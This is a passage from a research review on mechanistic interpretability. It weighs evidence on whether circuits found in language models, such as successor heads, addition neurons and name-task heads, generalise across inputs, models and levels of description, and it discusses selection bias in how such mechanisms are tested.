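The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 groups belong to one family, and close to 1, nearly every group is its own family. The link between stability and accuracy is only a correlation.

High stability isn't always desirable either. Sun tested another model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions made of "True", "False" and words such as "not". When "not" is the only operator, adding brackets shouldn't change the result, but the model used a different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the result, so it was appropriate that the model used different circuits, and its accuracy stayed about the same. Researchers therefore have to know in advance which inputs a model ought to treat alike.

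Different circuits can also use the same method, as Bayat Makou and colleagues showed for copying. Sun accepts that circuit stability can't detect this, but considers that a strength, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex than it needs to be and that simpler models tend to generalise better.

### Checking the weights or ordinary text

The successor head and L10H7 both passed two demanding checks. Researchers used each head's weights to work out what it does for every relevant token, then measured its effect on text that wasn't written for the experiment. Research on the name circuit and the verb circuit started with a single kind of sentence for each, and both descriptions failed when someone added a few words. This suggests that a claim about a mechanism is more likely to hold up if researchers didn't choose the inputs used to test it.

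Checking a mechanism improves its description, because researchers see the exceptions before they publish, but it doesn't make the mechanism general. Simplicity also partly explains the pattern. Researchers can read a head's behaviour from a table of weights only if the path from input to output is short, as it is when one matrix turns "7" into "8". They couldn't have done this for the name circuit, where many heads in several layers depend on one another. This explanation, too, is an inference from the cases.

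The shared addition neurons and the filter heads are exceptions, because researchers found both with prompts they had written themselves, yet both carried over to tasks or languages outside the search. The verb circuit is the opposite exception, since it worked well on Wikipedia sentences but not after an adverb.

### How often training text calls for a task

Models may develop general mechanisms for whatever their training text requires most often. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills roughly in order of how often the text requires them. The best evidence comes from Aoyama and colleagues, who changed the training text and found that no induction heads formed when too few passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. Both claims are about whether and when a mechanism forms, so it is a further inference that frequency also determines how widely the mechanism works.

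The format results are consistent with it. Sums in digits must be far more common in training text than sums in Italian words, though de Varda and colleagues didn't count them.

How often text requires a task does not fully explain which mechanisms carry over. English text requires verb agreement constantly, yet the circuit that researchers found for it in Pythia-1B mostly failed to control the verb after an adverb. Hardly anyone writes about the month twenty months after October, and Llama-3.1-8B often gets such questions wrong, but even then it usually computes the correct sum before failing to convert it to a month.

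The addition neurons suggest a better version of the explanation, in which the frequency of the operation matters rather than the frequency of the task. Questions about distant months are rare, but small sums are common, and a model can reuse what it learned from sums. Operations are much harder to count than tasks, but a researcher could test the explanation by training small models on text with fewer sums and checking whether they become worse at questions about months.

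### How the level of description changes the verdict

The arithmetic mechanism looks narrow when Nikankin and colleagues describe its neurons one at a time, and general when Feucht and colleagues describe the combined output of groups of neurons. Some of the neurons could fit both descriptions.

The name task shows the same effect across models. Xu found that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B all scored the right name above the wrong one in at least 99.6% of prompts. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token cut Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points, but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. The heads that mattered most attend to the repeated name in OLMo and to the right name in OLMoE. All three models may therefore share the mechanism if it is defined as "find the name that appears only once", but not if it is defined as a particular arrangement of heads.

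The explanation in terms of levels comes partly from Sun and partly from de Varda and colleagues, who distinguish the units a model uses from the procedure those units carry out. Applying it to all seven mechanisms is an inference.

Some failures remain at whatever level we describe a model's components. Godey and Artzi's models became confidently wrong when they had to copy a random block of 1,024 tokens, and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B got almost no sums right when the numbers had more digits than in training. The level of description matters most when a model answers correctly on both kinds of input and the question is whether it does so in the same way.

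### The mechanisms nobody has tested widely

Researchers call a mechanism general only after someone has tested it on many kinds of input, so the known examples are a biased sample. Ten of the 42 entries in the table are "untested", even though these are some of the most closely studied mechanisms in language models. Many other published circuits have been studied on only one task in one model. Some may be as general as successor heads, and others may be as limited as a single arithmetic rule.

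The bias can make mechanisms look narrower than they are. The first studies of arithmetic neurons tested only sums and similar problems, so they couldn't show that some of these neurons also help with months. Feucht and colleagues found this by testing months. Their own mechanism looks limited to one model mainly because they tested no others.

The choice of prompts can also bias the results of a single study. Sen Sharma and colleagues evaluated the filter heads only on prompts that the model answered correctly. This is sensible for explaining how a model succeeds, but the resulting success rates don't apply to all prompts. If the mechanism fails mostly on the excluded prompts, it will look more reliable than it is.

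Xu also raises the concern that if researchers try one way of choosing heads after another until an ablation has a large effect, that effect may be due to luck. To guard against this, Xu compares the chosen heads with random sets of heads. For example, removing the heads that attend to the right name in OLMoE lowered accuracy by 18 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison can't show whether the same heads matter on other prompts.

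Studies that test a whole set of variants, instead of following up one success, give a better idea of how common general mechanisms are, and their results are less encouraging. Rai and colleagues' circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs, though most of the pairs came from one task. Sun found about five families of circuits within addition alone. De Varda and colleagues found that only about a seventh of the digit circuit's units were also in the Spanish circuit.

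For a fair estimate, researchers would have to choose a sample of mechanisms before knowing how they perform, run all six kinds of test on each one, and publish the failures too. The sample would still leave out mechanisms that current methods can't find, which may well be the ones spread over the most components.
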